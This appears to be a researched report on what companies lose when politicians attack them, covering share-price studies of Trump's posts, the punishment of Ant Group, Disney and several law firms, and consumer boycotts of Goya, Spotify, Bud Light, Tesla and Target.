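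Ge and colleagues suggest that a price may fall and then recover because investors come to see the post as an empty threat. If Trump's complaint about the F-35 meant that Lockheed was about to lose a contract, its shares should have stayed down, but investors should have bought them back if they decided he would not act. Alternatively, posts may draw attention to a company and set off a burst of trading that has little to do with its prospects.

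Journalists soon noticed share prices recovering after Trump's attacks. In February 2017, Reuters' *The Impact of Trump Tweets on Company Shares Is Mostly Short Lived* (2017) reviewed the companies Trump had named, and the Wall Street Journal tracked 12 of them in a "Trump Target Index". According to Fortune, the index had risen 32.5 percent, which was more than the market. This does not show that attacks are harmless, because the index used raw prices and some of the companies might have risen further if Trump had not attacked them.

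### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement could be due to chance. In Ge and colleagues' sample, the unexplained movement of a share was typically about 1.24 percent a day. With eight hostile posts, the standard error of the average is about 0.44 percentage points (1.24 / √8), so a researcher could confidently distinguish an average loss from zero only if it reached almost 0.9 percent. With 37 posts, the threshold falls to about 0.4 percent, just above the first-day loss of 0.37 percent that Brans and Scholtens found. Juma'h and Alnsour found no significant effect in 58 posts about 23 companies, but they pooled praise with criticism, which would make a loss from the attacks easy to miss.

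Trump's posts also differed in what he threatened. Ge and colleagues found that posts moved prices by 1.14 percent before the inauguration and had no discernible effect afterwards. The later posts may have had less effect because they contained less of a threat. Before the inauguration, Trump had told the government to cancel an order from Boeing and had threatened General Motors and Toyota with a "big border tax". Ge and colleagues list only three hostile posts after the inauguration. In one, Trump complained that the retailer Nordstrom had treated his daughter unfairly. Another was about the insurer Aetna's losses under the Affordable Care Act. The third was the only one in which he proposed a penalty, a tax on the manufacturer Rexnord's products.

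Ge and colleagues checked whether official announcements had replaced Twitter as the source of news. They read the executive orders, memoranda and press releases up to July 2017, and only one, a press release praising ExxonMobil, named a company in their sample. They thought it more likely that Trump's posts had changed or that investors had grown used to them. His posts in the year before the election, when he was behind in the polls and had no power to carry out a threat, had no measurable effect on share prices.

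A company's dependence on the government may also matter. Toyota's American shares fell nearly 1 percent around the time of Trump's post about a border tax. When Trump attacked Nordstrom, its shares fell 0.7 percent in one minute, as Reuters reported, but ended up higher. Ge and colleagues suggest that Nordstrom's shares recovered because a retailer does not rely on government contracts or bailouts, but they had too few posts to test the idea.

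Finally, Ge and colleagues left out posts about media companies because Trump's long quarrel with the press made the effects hard to interpret, and Brans and Scholtens left out posts about companies whose top management changed. These exclusions make the estimates cleaner, but they also remove some of the cases in which an attack might do the most damage, such as a prolonged campaign or one that forces out a chief executive.

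### Evidence from the second term

On 7 August 2025, in his second term, Trump wrote that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Fortune (2025) reported that Intel's shares were down more than 3 percent by mid-morning. That is several times the average loss in the first-term studies, but it is a raw price change over part of one day. The day before, Senator Tom Cotton had written to Intel's chairman about Tan's ties to Chinese companies and a criminal case at Tan's former employer. Investors may have been reacting to those concerns too, or to the risk of losing Tan, as well as to any fear that the government would punish Intel.

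*Presidential Communication and Stock Market Reactions* (Wuthisatian, 2026) covers 40 presidential communications after the November 2024 election, a wider category than posts about named companies. Negative ones preceded an average abnormal loss of 1.23 percent over three days and a recovery of 1.05 percent by the tenth day, leaving a loss of about 0.2 percent. Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern.

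However, these results are suspiciously consistent, with between 93 and 100 percent of the events moving prices in the expected direction. If the shares were as noisy as those in Ge and colleagues' sample, an average loss of 1.23 percent over three days would produce a fall in only about seven cases out of ten. Broad groups of shares are less noisy than those of single companies, which might explain some of the difference. The selection may also have favoured statements already known for moving the market.

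Investors may also be learning to ignore repeated threats. Straight Arrow News' *The market largely ignores Trump’s posts. These are the exceptions* describes JPMorgan research on bond prices and Trump's posts about war in the Middle East. As the war continued, traders stopped treating each new threat as news, but posts that suggested the conflict was easing still moved the market. Shareholders may not react the way these bond traders did when Trump attacks a company for the first time.

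Many of Trump's recent targets cannot appear in share-price studies. Reuters' *From Wall Street to academia, who is in Trump's line of fire?* (December 2025) lists executives and institutions he had criticised, including Harvard University, which has no shares.

### What the estimates mean in dollars

For a company worth $100 billion, the estimates for hostile statements convert as follows.

| Study | Period measured | Abnormal return | Loss in value |
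|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, earlier version | Day of the post | −0.22% | $0.2 billion |
| Machus and colleagues, minute data | About half an hour | −0.4% | $0.4 billion |
| Machus and colleagues, daily data | Day of the post | −0.6% | $0.6 billion |
| Brans and Scholtens | Two days | −1.08% | $1.1 billion |
| Wuthisatian | Three days | −1.23% | $1.2 billion |

When one post lowers a company's market value by a billion dollars, its shareholders own something worth slightly less, but the company doesn't lose a billion dollars in cash. The lower price affects the company mainly when it sells new shares or pays its staff in them, and the effect is small. To raise $10 billion, it would have to sell about 10.1 percent of itself instead of 10 percent. If the price recovered within a week, the company could avoid even that cost by waiting.

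### Attacks backed by an order

A company's shares may fall only slightly after a president's threat, even if carrying it out would do great damage, because investors have to guess whether he will. Suppose that a cancelled contract and a ban would together destroy 20 percent of a $100 billion company's value, and that a hostile post raises the chance of both from zero to 5 percent. The company's value should then fall by 1 percent (0.05 × 20), to $99 billion. If the president later orders both, it falls by another $19 billion, to $80 billion. An event study of the post would measure only the first $1 billion of that loss.

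The first-term samples are of little use for estimating that second loss because they consist mostly of statements rather than government actions. Ge and colleagues found no executive order or memorandum up to July 2017 that named a listed company. The nearest evidence concerns trade, where the president makes many of the decisions himself. Abdi and colleagues found that Trump's negative posts about the trade war with China, unlike most of his posts about the economy, moved the American market, though only for about half an hour. Wu, Pandey and Lirely (2020), in *The Influence of US Presidential Tweets on Global Markets*, found a lasting fall in foreign countries' share prices when he escalated a trade dispute with them, while his posts about single companies had only a brief effect. Investors seem to take his words more seriously when he can act on them, but the effect of a tariff on a whole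 country is a poor guide to the effect of a sanction against one company.

A recovery in the share price is also hard to interpret, because the company may have given in. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reports that companies respond to Trump's attacks by lobbying his administration, apologising in public or showing that they have changed their ways. Investors who expect a company to do this have good reason to buy its shares soon after an attack, and the price would then recover because they expect the company to give in. None of these event studies separates the companies that gave in from those that held out, so a company cannot use them to estimate what it would lose by keeping a commitment that the president wants it to drop.

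## What companies lose when a government acts on its threats

Companies have lost anywhere from almost nothing to three quarters of their value when governments carried out threats against them. The heaviest losses fell on companies that needed the government's permission to operate and could not realistically fight it in court. Most of the American law firms that President Trump punished by executive order in 2025 grew that year, whether they sued or settled, but the courts blocked the orders before they could do their full damage.

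### What a government's favour is worth

The share-price reaction to a rumour or a hostile post reflects only part of what a company stands to lose. Fisman found a way to estimate the rest in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001). The paper studies Indonesia under President Suharto, whose family and friends controlled many large companies. Between 1995 and 1997, six bouts of rumours about Suharto's health reached the Jakarta stock market, and each raised the chance that these companies would lose their protector.

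A Jakarta consultancy, the Castle Group, had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. The groups belonging to Suharto's children scored 5. Fisman applied the ratings to 79 listed companies and compared their returns during each episode. In all six, returns were 0.24 to 0.95 percentage points lower for each step up the scale. Other kinds of bad news did not have this effect. In the days after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, for example, a company's rating made no difference to its return.

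The gap between companies was wider when the rumour was more serious. Fisman judged seriousness by how far the whole Jakarta market moved, after removing the part that other Asian markets could explain. Pooling the six episodes gave this estimate of the effect of one step up the scale, in percentage points:

effect of one step = −0.19 + 0.28 × M

M is the market's return in percent. Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would have fallen if Suharto had died suddenly, and their most common answer was 20 percent. Setting M to −20 gives an extra loss of 5.8 points for each step up the scale, so a company at the top, four steps above the bottom, would have lost about 23 points more than one at the bottom.

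That figure depends on the bankers' guess and, as Fisman acknowledges, extends the estimate well beyond the rumours behind it. Suharto's actual fall in May 1998 could not confirm it, because riots and a currency collapse hit share prices at the same time. The 23 points also measure the loss of special favours, so they don't apply to a company that never had any, though a hostile government may take away other things it needs.

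### Ant Group and Alibaba

In October 2020 Ant Group, the Chinese payments and lending company, was about to raise some $34 billion at a valuation above $300 billion, in what would have been the largest share sale up to then. It needed permission to sell the shares. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing China's banks of thinking like pawnshops and its regulators of stifling innovation. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of the loans they issued jointly with banks. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to begin.

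The government had a serious case. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent on its own balance sheet, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Alibaba, the online retailer Ma had co-founded, owned a third of Ant. It had pressed merchants not to sell on rival sites, a practice that competition authorities elsewhere might also have punished. In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for the practice.

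The fine was a tiny part of what Alibaba's shareholders lost. Between October 2020 and October 2022, the company's market value fell by about four fifths, from roughly $850 billion to under $200 billion. Beijing's punishment caused only part of that fall. China's economy also slowed, newer shopping apps took customers, and American regulators threatened to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges. An index of technology companies listed in Hong Kong fell by about three quarters from its peak in February 2021. Subtracting the index's fall from Alibaba's would remove most of the loss, but it would also remove some of the effect of the punishment, because Beijing was punishing many other companies in the index too.

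Price changes on the days of major announcements give a narrower estimate. Alibaba's New York shares fell about 8 percent when the exchange suspended Ant's share sale and 13 percent when the regulator announced its investigation in December. They rose 9 percent on the first trading day after the fine, presumably because investors had feared worse. Over the three days combined, the company lost about 13 percent of its value (0.92 × 0.87 × 1.09 = 0.87). These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market, and they exclude the effect of anything investors learned between the announcements.

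Both companies gave in. Alibaba accepted the fine and later pledged 100 billion yuan to the government's "common prosperity" campaign. Ant reorganised itself under the central bank's supervision, and Ma gave up control of it in January 2023. That July, regulators fined Ant about $1 billion, and Ant offered to buy back shares at a valuation of around $79 billion, three quarters less than in 2020. Alibaba's shareholders lost heavily, but its customers mostly stayed, and its revenue grew 19 percent in the year to March 2022.

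### Disney and Florida

Disney's dispute with Florida was almost as famous, but it is hard to find any large loss to the company. In March 2022 Disney, under pressure from its employees, came out against a state law restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Governor Ron DeSantis and the legislature responded by targeting the special district that had let Disney run its own local government around Walt Disney World since 1967. Legislators first voted to dissolve the district, then let DeSantis replace its board with his own appointees. DeSantis argued that no company should have its own government, and that Disney's competitors in Florida had no such privilege.

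Disney's shares fell about 44 percent in 2022, but this is weak evidence that the dispute hurt the company, because Disney was losing billions of dollars on streaming that year and Netflix's shares fell even further. The parks business is a better measure, and its operating profit rose in the year to September 2023. Profit at Walt Disney World slipped in the middle of that year, which Disney put down partly to the end of the resort's anniversary celebrations. The dispute may also have hurt Florida, since Disney cancelled a $1 billion office campus in May 2023 that would have brought about 2,000 jobs to the state, though it cited business conditions.

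Disney sued in April 2023, claiming the state had retaliated against it for its speech, and lost in January 2024. The judge held that a company cannot overturn a law that is constitutional on its face by showing that legislators passed it to punish someone. Disney appealed, then settled. It had lost control of its local government but kept its business, and a June 2024 agreement allowed it to invest up to $17 billion in the resort over the following decades with the new board's support.

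### The orders against law firms

Trump's orders against law firms allow a closer comparison, because similar companies faced the same threat and responded differently. The first, on 6 March 2025, was against Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016 and opposed Trump's challenges to the 2020 election result. Orders against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey followed. The orders were meant to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, bar them from federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, as the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports.

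The disclosure rule was probably the most dangerous part. Judge Howell noted that only about 24 of Perkins Coie's roughly 2,500 lawyers and staff held clearances (*Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2025). But the firm's 15 largest clients, who supplied almost a quarter of its revenue, all held government contracts or subcontracts. Jenner & Block got 40 percent of its income from government contractors, according to JURIST's *US federal court permanently blocks executive order targeting law firm* (2025). The government could therefore hurt both firms badly through their clients, without being a major customer itself.

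Some clients left. Summaries of the rulings in IFLR, a legal trade publication, refer to "substantial" lost revenue at Perkins Coie and to several WilmerHale clients who cited the executive order when they cut back or ended their work with the firm. Perkins Coie laid off about 5 percent of its professional staff in June 2025, which it attributed to a yearlong business review (Dong, 2025, *Perkins Coie Lays Off 5% Of Staff Amid Strategic Review*). In November it agreed to merge with Ashurst, a London firm. Its managing partner, quoted in Above the Law's *Perkins Coie's Leader Says Trump's Executive Order Had Nothing To Do With...*, denied any link between the order and the merger. Outsiders cannot verify that denial or the firm's explanation for the layoffs.

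Judge Howell blocked most of the Perkins Coie order within a week, and by the end of June all four firms that sued had won permanent rulings. Howell found that the order punished the firm for its clients and its opinions. The government replied that a president must be free to decide whom to trust with secrets. In a statement reported in Axios' *Read* (2025), the White House called such decisions "core executive powers" outside the judiciary's authority. The government also accused Perkins Coie of racial discrimination, citing its diversity programmes. On appeal, the Justice Department argued that lower courts were encroaching on the president's power over national security, according to The Law Reporters' *US Appeals Court Questions Trump's Bid to Punish Major Law Firms*. A three-judge panel heard the appeal in May 2026. One legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Makes Little Headway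 in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the part about clearances was among the government's best chances of a reversal.

### Settling compared with suing

Nine firms made deals, promising a total of $940 million in free legal work for causes the administration favoured, according to Lat's *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny*. Kirkland & Ellis promised $125 million, a little over 1 percent of its 2025 revenue. Brad Karp, who led Paul Weiss, suggested to colleagues that without a deal, partners and clients might have left for other firms (The New York Times' *Why Big Law Firms Aren't Standing Together Against Trump's Assault*, 2025).

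The table shows 2025 growth at firms with published figures. It draws on Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out* (2026), which covers the annual ranking of the 100 highest-earning American firms, and on LawFuel's *$12 Million Paydays, a $10 Billion Firm, and Biglaw's Best Run* (2026). The figures for Jenner & Block come from Adcox's *Jenner & Block Sees Another Double-Digit Growth Year in Revenue, Profit* (2026).

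| Firm | Response | Revenue | Revenue per lawyer | Profit per equity partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner & Block | Sued | +15% | +12% | +18% |
| Susman Godfrey | Sued | – | +20% | – |
| Paul Weiss | Settled | – | +10% | +14% |
| Kirkland & Ellis | Settled | +20% | +11% | +20% |
| Latham & Watkins | Settled | +19% | – | +21% |
| Simpson Thacher | Settled | +23% | – | +12% |
| Skadden | Settled | +11% | +12% | – |
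| All 100 firms | | +13% | +9% | +14% |

Neither response stands out as better. The table overstates how well both groups did, because some figures come from top-ten lists and it omits Perkins Coie and WilmerHale, the two firms with documented client losses. Still, LawFuel reports that nearly all of the 13 firms that received orders or made deals increased their revenue in 2025. Jenner & Block's leaders said their results did not come from clients' reactions to the order, and the firm's revenue had grown even faster the year before, by 17 percent.

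Staff figures slightly favour suing over settling. Lat's headcounts for March to September 2025 show that the nine settling firms lost an average of 4.9 percent of their lawyers. The average loss was 2.8 percent for the four firms that sued and Covington & Burling, which Trump had targeted with a narrower memorandum. But a few firms strongly affect these averages. Without A&O Shearman and Cadwalader, which lost 10 and 11 percent, the settling firms' average would be about 3.3 percent. A&O Shearman had announced cuts after a merger, before Trump took office. Among the firms that sued, Perkins Coie lost 8 percent and Jenner & Block had no net loss.

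Paul Weiss shows that a firm can lose people and still prosper. *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* (Strom, 2026) reports that more than 260 lawyers left in the year after the firm's deal, 70 percent more than in the previous year. One of them, the former federal prosecutor Damian Williams, went to Jenner & Block. Yet Karp said in September 2025 that revenue, profits and demand were up by double digits, in a statement reprinted in Above the Law's *Paul, Weiss Is Having A Great Year* (2025).

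Some of the firms that settled also lost business from clients. Companies including Microsoft and McDonald's dropped such firms from high-profile cases or scaled back their relationships with them (Brown, 2025, *How Law Firms Respond to Executive Orders May Cost Them Clients*). Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over* reports that the Wall Street Journal counted at least 11 big companies moving work away, but it calls the business impact "more muted". A recruiter quoted in the ABA Journal's *Some want to leave law firms with White House agreements* said partners moved mostly for their clients' sake, and that some junior lawyers wanted to avoid firms on either side of the fight.

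None of this shows what a firm would have lost by choosing differently. Of the nine firms that settled, only Paul Weiss had received an order, so the comparison is largely between firms the government punished and firms it had only threatened. The firms also chose for reasons that affect their income. John Keker, a litigator quoted in the Daily Journal's *A year after Trump's law firm orders*, said a firm like his had no corporate partners worrying whether the government would approve their deals. Firms with large merger practices had more to lose by suing, and 2025 was a good year for mergers.

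Settling may also protect a firm less than it appears to. Howell observed that the published deals seemed to postpone the threat of an order without removing it. In July 2026 Masnick wrote in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* that the deals themselves were now creating a fight with Trump. By contrast, Strom reported in March that Trump had not targeted another law firm since the judges ruled.

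### What separates large losses from small ones

Dependence on the state explains much of the difference, as Fisman's ratings would predict. Ant could not lend or sell shares without a regulator's consent. Disney needed a local government to maintain roads and approve buildings, but Florida needed the resort's visitors and taxes, so both sides had reason to compromise. The law firms were in between, because their lawyers could do most of their work without a security clearance but many of their clients needed federal contracts.

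Courts protected the law firms partly because Trump's orders stated why he had chosen each one. David McGowan, a law professor quoted by Strom, said the retaliatory purpose was "transparently declared". Florida put its measure against Disney into an ordinary statute, and Disney lost. An official who wants to punish a company can give a neutral reason instead, though judges do not always accept it. In March 2026 a judge threw out subpoenas to Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell after finding that the stated reason was a pretext. Even a company that wins may lose clients while it waits for a ruling, and it can lose them quickly if they hold federal contracts.

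How private customers react depends on what they are buying and how exposed they are to government retaliation. Alibaba's shoppers and Disney's visitors risked nothing by staying, while a defence contractor that kept Perkins Coie risked annoying the agency that paid it. But clients want a law firm that will stand up to their opponents, so some companies had reason to distrust the firms that settled. Customers are more likely to support a company that resists the government when they value independence in what they buy, so a company that sells something else may not get the same support.

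These cases are a poor sample for estimating a typical loss. Ant's story is famous partly because its share sale would have broken a record, and measuring its loss from the sale's planned valuation assumes that the optimism of 2020 would have lasted. The law firms that sued had unusually strong legal claims, and a company with a weaker claim might never go to court. Companies that give in before the government issues an order seldom appear in such comparisons. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Is Standing Down* (2025) cites a Washington Post finding that large firms represented the plaintiffs in 15 percent of cases against Trump's executive orders between January and mid-September 2025, compared with roughly 75 percent in the same part of his first term. Trump had named only a handful of firms, so many of the firms that stayed away had never been threatened themselves.

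## How much do political boycotts cost, and when do the losses last?

Most political boycotts do little measurable harm to a company's sales, and any harm usually fades within weeks. Bud Light and Tesla are the best-documented exceptions. Bud Light lost more than a quarter of its sales in 2023 and had not recovered a year later. Tesla may have lost more than a million sales because of its chief executive's politics, though that estimate is disputed.

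### Boycotts that did not hurt sales

When Goya's chief executive praised Trump in July 2020, journalists expected a boycott to do the company serious harm. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), over 1,500 news stories had Goya in the headline, but only 18 of them mentioned the "buycott", in which supporters bought Goya products to back the company. Goya's customers also seemed likely to take offence, because they were more concentrated in Democratic counties than the customers of any other brand in a group of 300 leading ones.

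Tuchman and colleagues followed 33,486 households that had bought Goya products in 2019 or 2020, adjusting for seasons, prices, holidays and the pandemic. Goya's sales rose 22 percent over the two weeks after the remarks, and 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties. Latino households, Goya's core customers, did not significantly cut their purchases. After three weeks the researchers could no longer detect any gain. The buycott outweighed the boycott partly because any household could start buying Goya, but only the roughly 7 percent of American households that already bought it regularly could stop.

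Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on “Frontiers”*, doubt that politics explains the whole rise in Goya's sales. Sales rose 9.2 percent even in heavily Democratic counties, perhaps because Trump and his daughter Ivanka posed with Goya products, giving the company a free celebrity endorsement. They also note that a boycott can succeed without reducing sales. For example, Goya's board censured the chief executive less than six months later.

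The same team then studied a left-wing boycott of Spotify. In January 2022 the singer Neil Young demanded that Spotify remove his music because it would not restrict what he considered Covid misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast. Spotify's shares fell 12 percent at about that time, and the media largely blamed the controversy. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023), in *Rejoinder*, checked the card payments of 1.56 million Americans and found that subscriptions and revenue kept growing at their earlier rate over the next eight weeks. Some subscribers may have stayed because they would have lost their personalised playlists. The data do not cover users of the free version, some of whom may have left.

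### What happens across many companies

Famous boycotts may not be typical. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) studied 116 occasions between 2011 and early 2022 when American companies took controversial stances on subjects such as abortion and gun control. They used card payments covering about a fifth of US consumer spending, and inferred people's views from their donations and other purchases. They estimated what each company would have sold without the stance by combining its past sales with those of other companies, weighted so that the combination had closely tracked the company's sales for the previous two years.

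When a quarter of consumers had heard about a stance, donors who agreed with it spent 19 percent more at the company over the next month, while donors who disagreed spent 12 percent less. The company's total revenue rose about 3 percent, and in later months the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. But only about 3 percent of consumers had heard of the median stance. If the effect grows in proportion to awareness, as Conway and Boxell assume, opposed donors would have cut their spending by about 1.4 percent (12 × 3/25) in response to the median stance.

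Whether a company gains or loses depends on who its customers are. With two groups of customers, the calculation is:

change in revenue = a × (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂)

Here a is the share of customers who hear about the stance, s₁ is the share of revenue that comes from supporters, and e₁ is the change in spending by supporters who hear about it. For opponents, the same quantities are s₂ and e₂. Suppose that supporters who hear spend 20 percent more, opponents who hear spend 25 percent less, and a quarter of customers hear. If supporters provide 60 percent of revenue and opponents the rest, revenue rises by 0.5 percent (0.25 × (12 − 10)). If supporters provide 40 percent, it falls by 1.75 percent (0.25 × (8 − 15)).

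The companies in the sample tended to take stances their customers already agreed with, which partly explains the average gain. A company that keeps a safety commitment its customers dislike should expect a worse result.

A company's total revenue can also recover even though some of its old customers have not returned. The gap in spending between people who agreed and people who disagreed only halved over ten months, and among donors it persisted for two years. Conway and Boxell found no clear effect on share prices or on the number of workers joining and leaving, but share prices vary so much that an effect as small as the one on revenue could go undetected.

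Consumers seem to react even less to news about a company's conduct than to an explicit stance. Danye Wang compared reports of bad environmental, social or governance behaviour by more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020 with visits to their shops and card spending. The reports had only a marginal effect on customers, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*.

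### Bud Light

Conway and Boxell left out brands sold only through other companies' shops, and their data end before the Bud Light boycott, the most damaging of recent years. In April 2023 Bud Light, then the best-selling beer in the United States, worked with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney on a social media promotion, and prominent conservatives called for a boycott.

*Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) compares Bud Light's sales in a panel of 150,000 households with the brand's sales and seasonal patterns in 2021 and 2022. Over the first three months of the boycott, sales were about 28 percent lower, with declines of 32 percent in Republican counties and 22 percent in Democratic ones. In the last quarter of 2023, sales were down 32 percent nationally, and the gap between Republican and Democratic counties had narrowed because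 sales in Democratic counties had fallen further.

Liaukonyte and her co-authors attribute this later decline largely to shops and bars giving Bud Light less shelf space and fewer taps, which made the beer harder to buy even for people who had never joined the boycott. A former Anheuser-Busch sales executive had predicted this in June 2023, in Hetzner's *Bud Light only has a few months to prevent sustained market share* (2023), because retailers reallocate their shelves each September based on recent sales. Fortune (2024) reported that Bud Light's share of beer sales in American shops had fallen from above 10 percent in February 2023 to 6.5 percent by July 2024.

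Aljoscha Janssen, an economist at Singapore Management University, studied what Bud Light's customers bought instead. *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) uses a household panel covering 2021 to 2023 to compare 585 households that had regularly bought Bud Light with households that mostly bought other light beers. The Bud Light households cut their purchases of it by 34 to 37 percent, or about 160 ounces (roughly thirteen cans) a month. They bought 70 to 90 ounces more of other beers and no more wine or spirits, so these replaced only about half of the lost beer.

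That is a replaceability of about 0.5. But the figure may not apply to military purchases, because beer drinkers can drink less beer, while a government that wants a particular military system may be less flexible.

Vikas Mittal, a marketing professor, thinks the boycott only triggered a decline that was "years in the making". In *Bud Light Is Still Sinking. Here’s Why it Really Lost its Crown* (Mittal, 2023), he cites poor results in blind taste tests and a fall in the parent company's customer satisfaction score, from 84 in 2019 to 79 in 2022. The satisfaction evidence is weak because the industry average in 2022 was only one point higher. Still, if Bud Light's sales were already falling, a comparison with 2021 and 2022 would attribute some of that decline to the boycott.

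The boycott almost certainly explains more than ten points of the fall in Republican counties. The estimate of about ten points assumes that none of the 22 percent fall in Democratic counties was political, but many boycotters live in those counties, and a gradual loss of popularity would not suddenly accelerate in April. More than 60 percent of surveyed customers who cut back also gave the brand's values or image as the reason. A weak product helps explain why customers found it easy to leave, but it is a poorer explanation for the timing.

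### Tesla

Tesla's case is different because its chief executive, Elon Musk, kept giving his political opponents new reasons to avoid its cars. He bought Twitter in October 2022, spent about $300 million supporting Republican candidates in the 2024 election and then led the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that without his politics, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025, an increase of 67 to 83 percent.

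The researchers used monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid vehicles in each county. An ordinary difference-in-differences comparison did not work, because Tesla had been gaining popularity faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones before Musk bought Twitter.

Their first solution was to assume that the earlier trend would have continued. Before October 2022, the gap in monthly Tesla registrations between a wholly Democratic county and a wholly Republican one grew by 0.147 per 10,000 vehicles each month. Afterwards it shrank by 0.048 a month. The difference between these trends is 0.195, which gives this estimate of a county's lost monthly sales per 10,000 vehicles:

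lost sales = 0.195 × m × D

m is the number of months since October 2022, and D is the Democratic share of the vote. After 30 months, a county that was 60 percent Democratic would be buying about 3.5 fewer Teslas a month for every 10,000 vehicles on its roads. Adding up the counties gives the lower figure of about 1 million cars. The formula assumes that Republicans did not respond to Musk's politics at all, which agrees with surveys in which he put off many Democrats and attracted very few Republicans.

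The researchers applied the same method to other electric and hybrid vehicles and found that rivals gained 0.98 sales for each one Tesla lost. Their second solution compared Tesla's sales with its rivals' within each county, which removes any general change in how much Democrats wanted electric or hybrid cars. Because rivals gained about one sale for each one Tesla lost, every lost sale changed the gap between them by about two. The researchers therefore halved the change in the gap to estimate Tesla's loss, which gave the higher figure of 1.26 million.

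Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reported that industry analysts were sceptical of the study. Its estimates imply that Tesla would have sold about a million cars a year in the United States without Musk's political activity, but the company sold only about 671,000 in 2023, its best year. Kenneth Gillingham, the lead author, replied that Tesla had planned for even higher sales and was still expanding its factories when sales flattened.

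Tesla's plans suggest that it could have built the cars, but people might not have bought them. The first method extends a trend for two and a half years, and fast-growing companies seldom grow that steadily for so long. The second avoids this assumption but would still attribute to Musk any sales Tesla lost because Democrats turned to its rivals for another reason, such as newer models that appealed to them. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Tesla's popularity in Democratic counties began to fall soon after Musk bought Twitter, and the estimated loss grew faster in late 2024, when he was campaigning for Trump.

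### Target

The boycott of Target, an American chain of general stores, is particularly relevant to safety commitments because activists were punishing the company for dropping a promise. On 24 January 2025 Target announced that it was ending diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Compared with a year earlier, visits were 5 to 11.8 percent higher in the first four weeks of 2025 and 4, 8.6 and 3.9 percent lower in the next three, according to figures from the location-data company Placer.ai published by Retail Brew (2025).

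Visits to Target were down an average of 6.2 percent over the first eight weeks (Fortune, 2025), and the decline continued into the summer. Newman's *Target's foot traffic fell for the fourth month in a row* (2025) reported in June that visits had fallen in 16 of the previous 18 weeks. One organiser, quoted in Fortune (2025), claimed in August that visits had fallen every week, but the June figures contradict this.

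Visits to Costco, a warehouse chain that publicly defended its DEI policies, rose 7.5 percent in March 2025 while visits to Target fell 6.5 percent, according to Fortune's *Target’s foot traffic keeps falling amid boycotts and slashed DEI efforts* (2025). Treating the gap of 14 percentage points as Target's loss would double-count any customers who moved from Target to Costco. Easter also moved from March in 2024 to April in 2025, which would have made Target's March look worse.

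Walmart also retreated from DEI, but *DEI Changes Affect Traffic at Retail Stores* (2025) reports that its visits held fairly steady in early 2025 and that visits by Black shoppers rose 3.8 percent. Target's policy alone may therefore not explain its losses. Perhaps the organised campaign against Target made the difference. Customers may also have expected more of Target because it had been a prominent supporter of diversity. eMarketer notes that people were spending less on inessential goods at the time, which could have hurt Target too. The sharp change after Target's announcement makes some boycott effect likely, but year-on-year visits cannot show how large it was.

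### Why some losses last

The four cases with sales estimates suggest several conditions for a lasting loss.

| Company | Close substitutes | Support from the other side | Visible to other people | Loss of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goya | For beans, less so for seasoning | Strong | Rarely | None overall |
| Spotify | Yes, but without the user's playlists | Little | Rarely | None detected |
| Bud Light | Yes | Little | In bars and at parties | More than a year |
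| Tesla | Yes | Little | Yes | Still growing after 30 months |

Boycotts are easy to join when close substitutes are available. Jūra Liaukonytė told MPR News (*Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion*, 2023) that the Goya boycott worked best on products such as beans, which other brands also sell, and less well on its adobo seasoning. Bud Light drinkers could buy Coors Light or Miller Lite from the same shelf, and many people cannot tell the three apart in a blind tasting.

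Losses also depend on whether the offended people are customers, as the revenue formula implies. Tesla sold mainly to Democrats, and Musk antagonised them. Bud Light's customers were politically mixed, so it was likely to offend many of them whichever side it took. Goya's chief executive also offended the company's core customers, but they kept buying, apparently because habit and a liking for products they could not easily replace mattered more to them.

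People who use a product in public have an extra reason to join a boycott, because others can see what they choose. Among people who bought Bud Light before the boycott, self-described social drinkers were more likely to have stopped buying it than those who mostly drank in private. Driving a Tesla is also much more visible to others than buying a particular brand of beans.

A company's own response can also lengthen a boycott. Anheuser-Busch put the managers responsible for the promotion on leave and issued a statement that satisfied few people. Zahn (2023) reported in *The boycott against Bud Light is hammering sales. Experts explain why* that the response angered people on the left as well. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) gives this as one reason Bud Light, unlike Goya, got no buycott. Target had a similar problem. IADS's *DEI at a crossroads* describes a "double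 bind" in which dropping its diversity programmes lost the company supporters without protecting it from conservatives.

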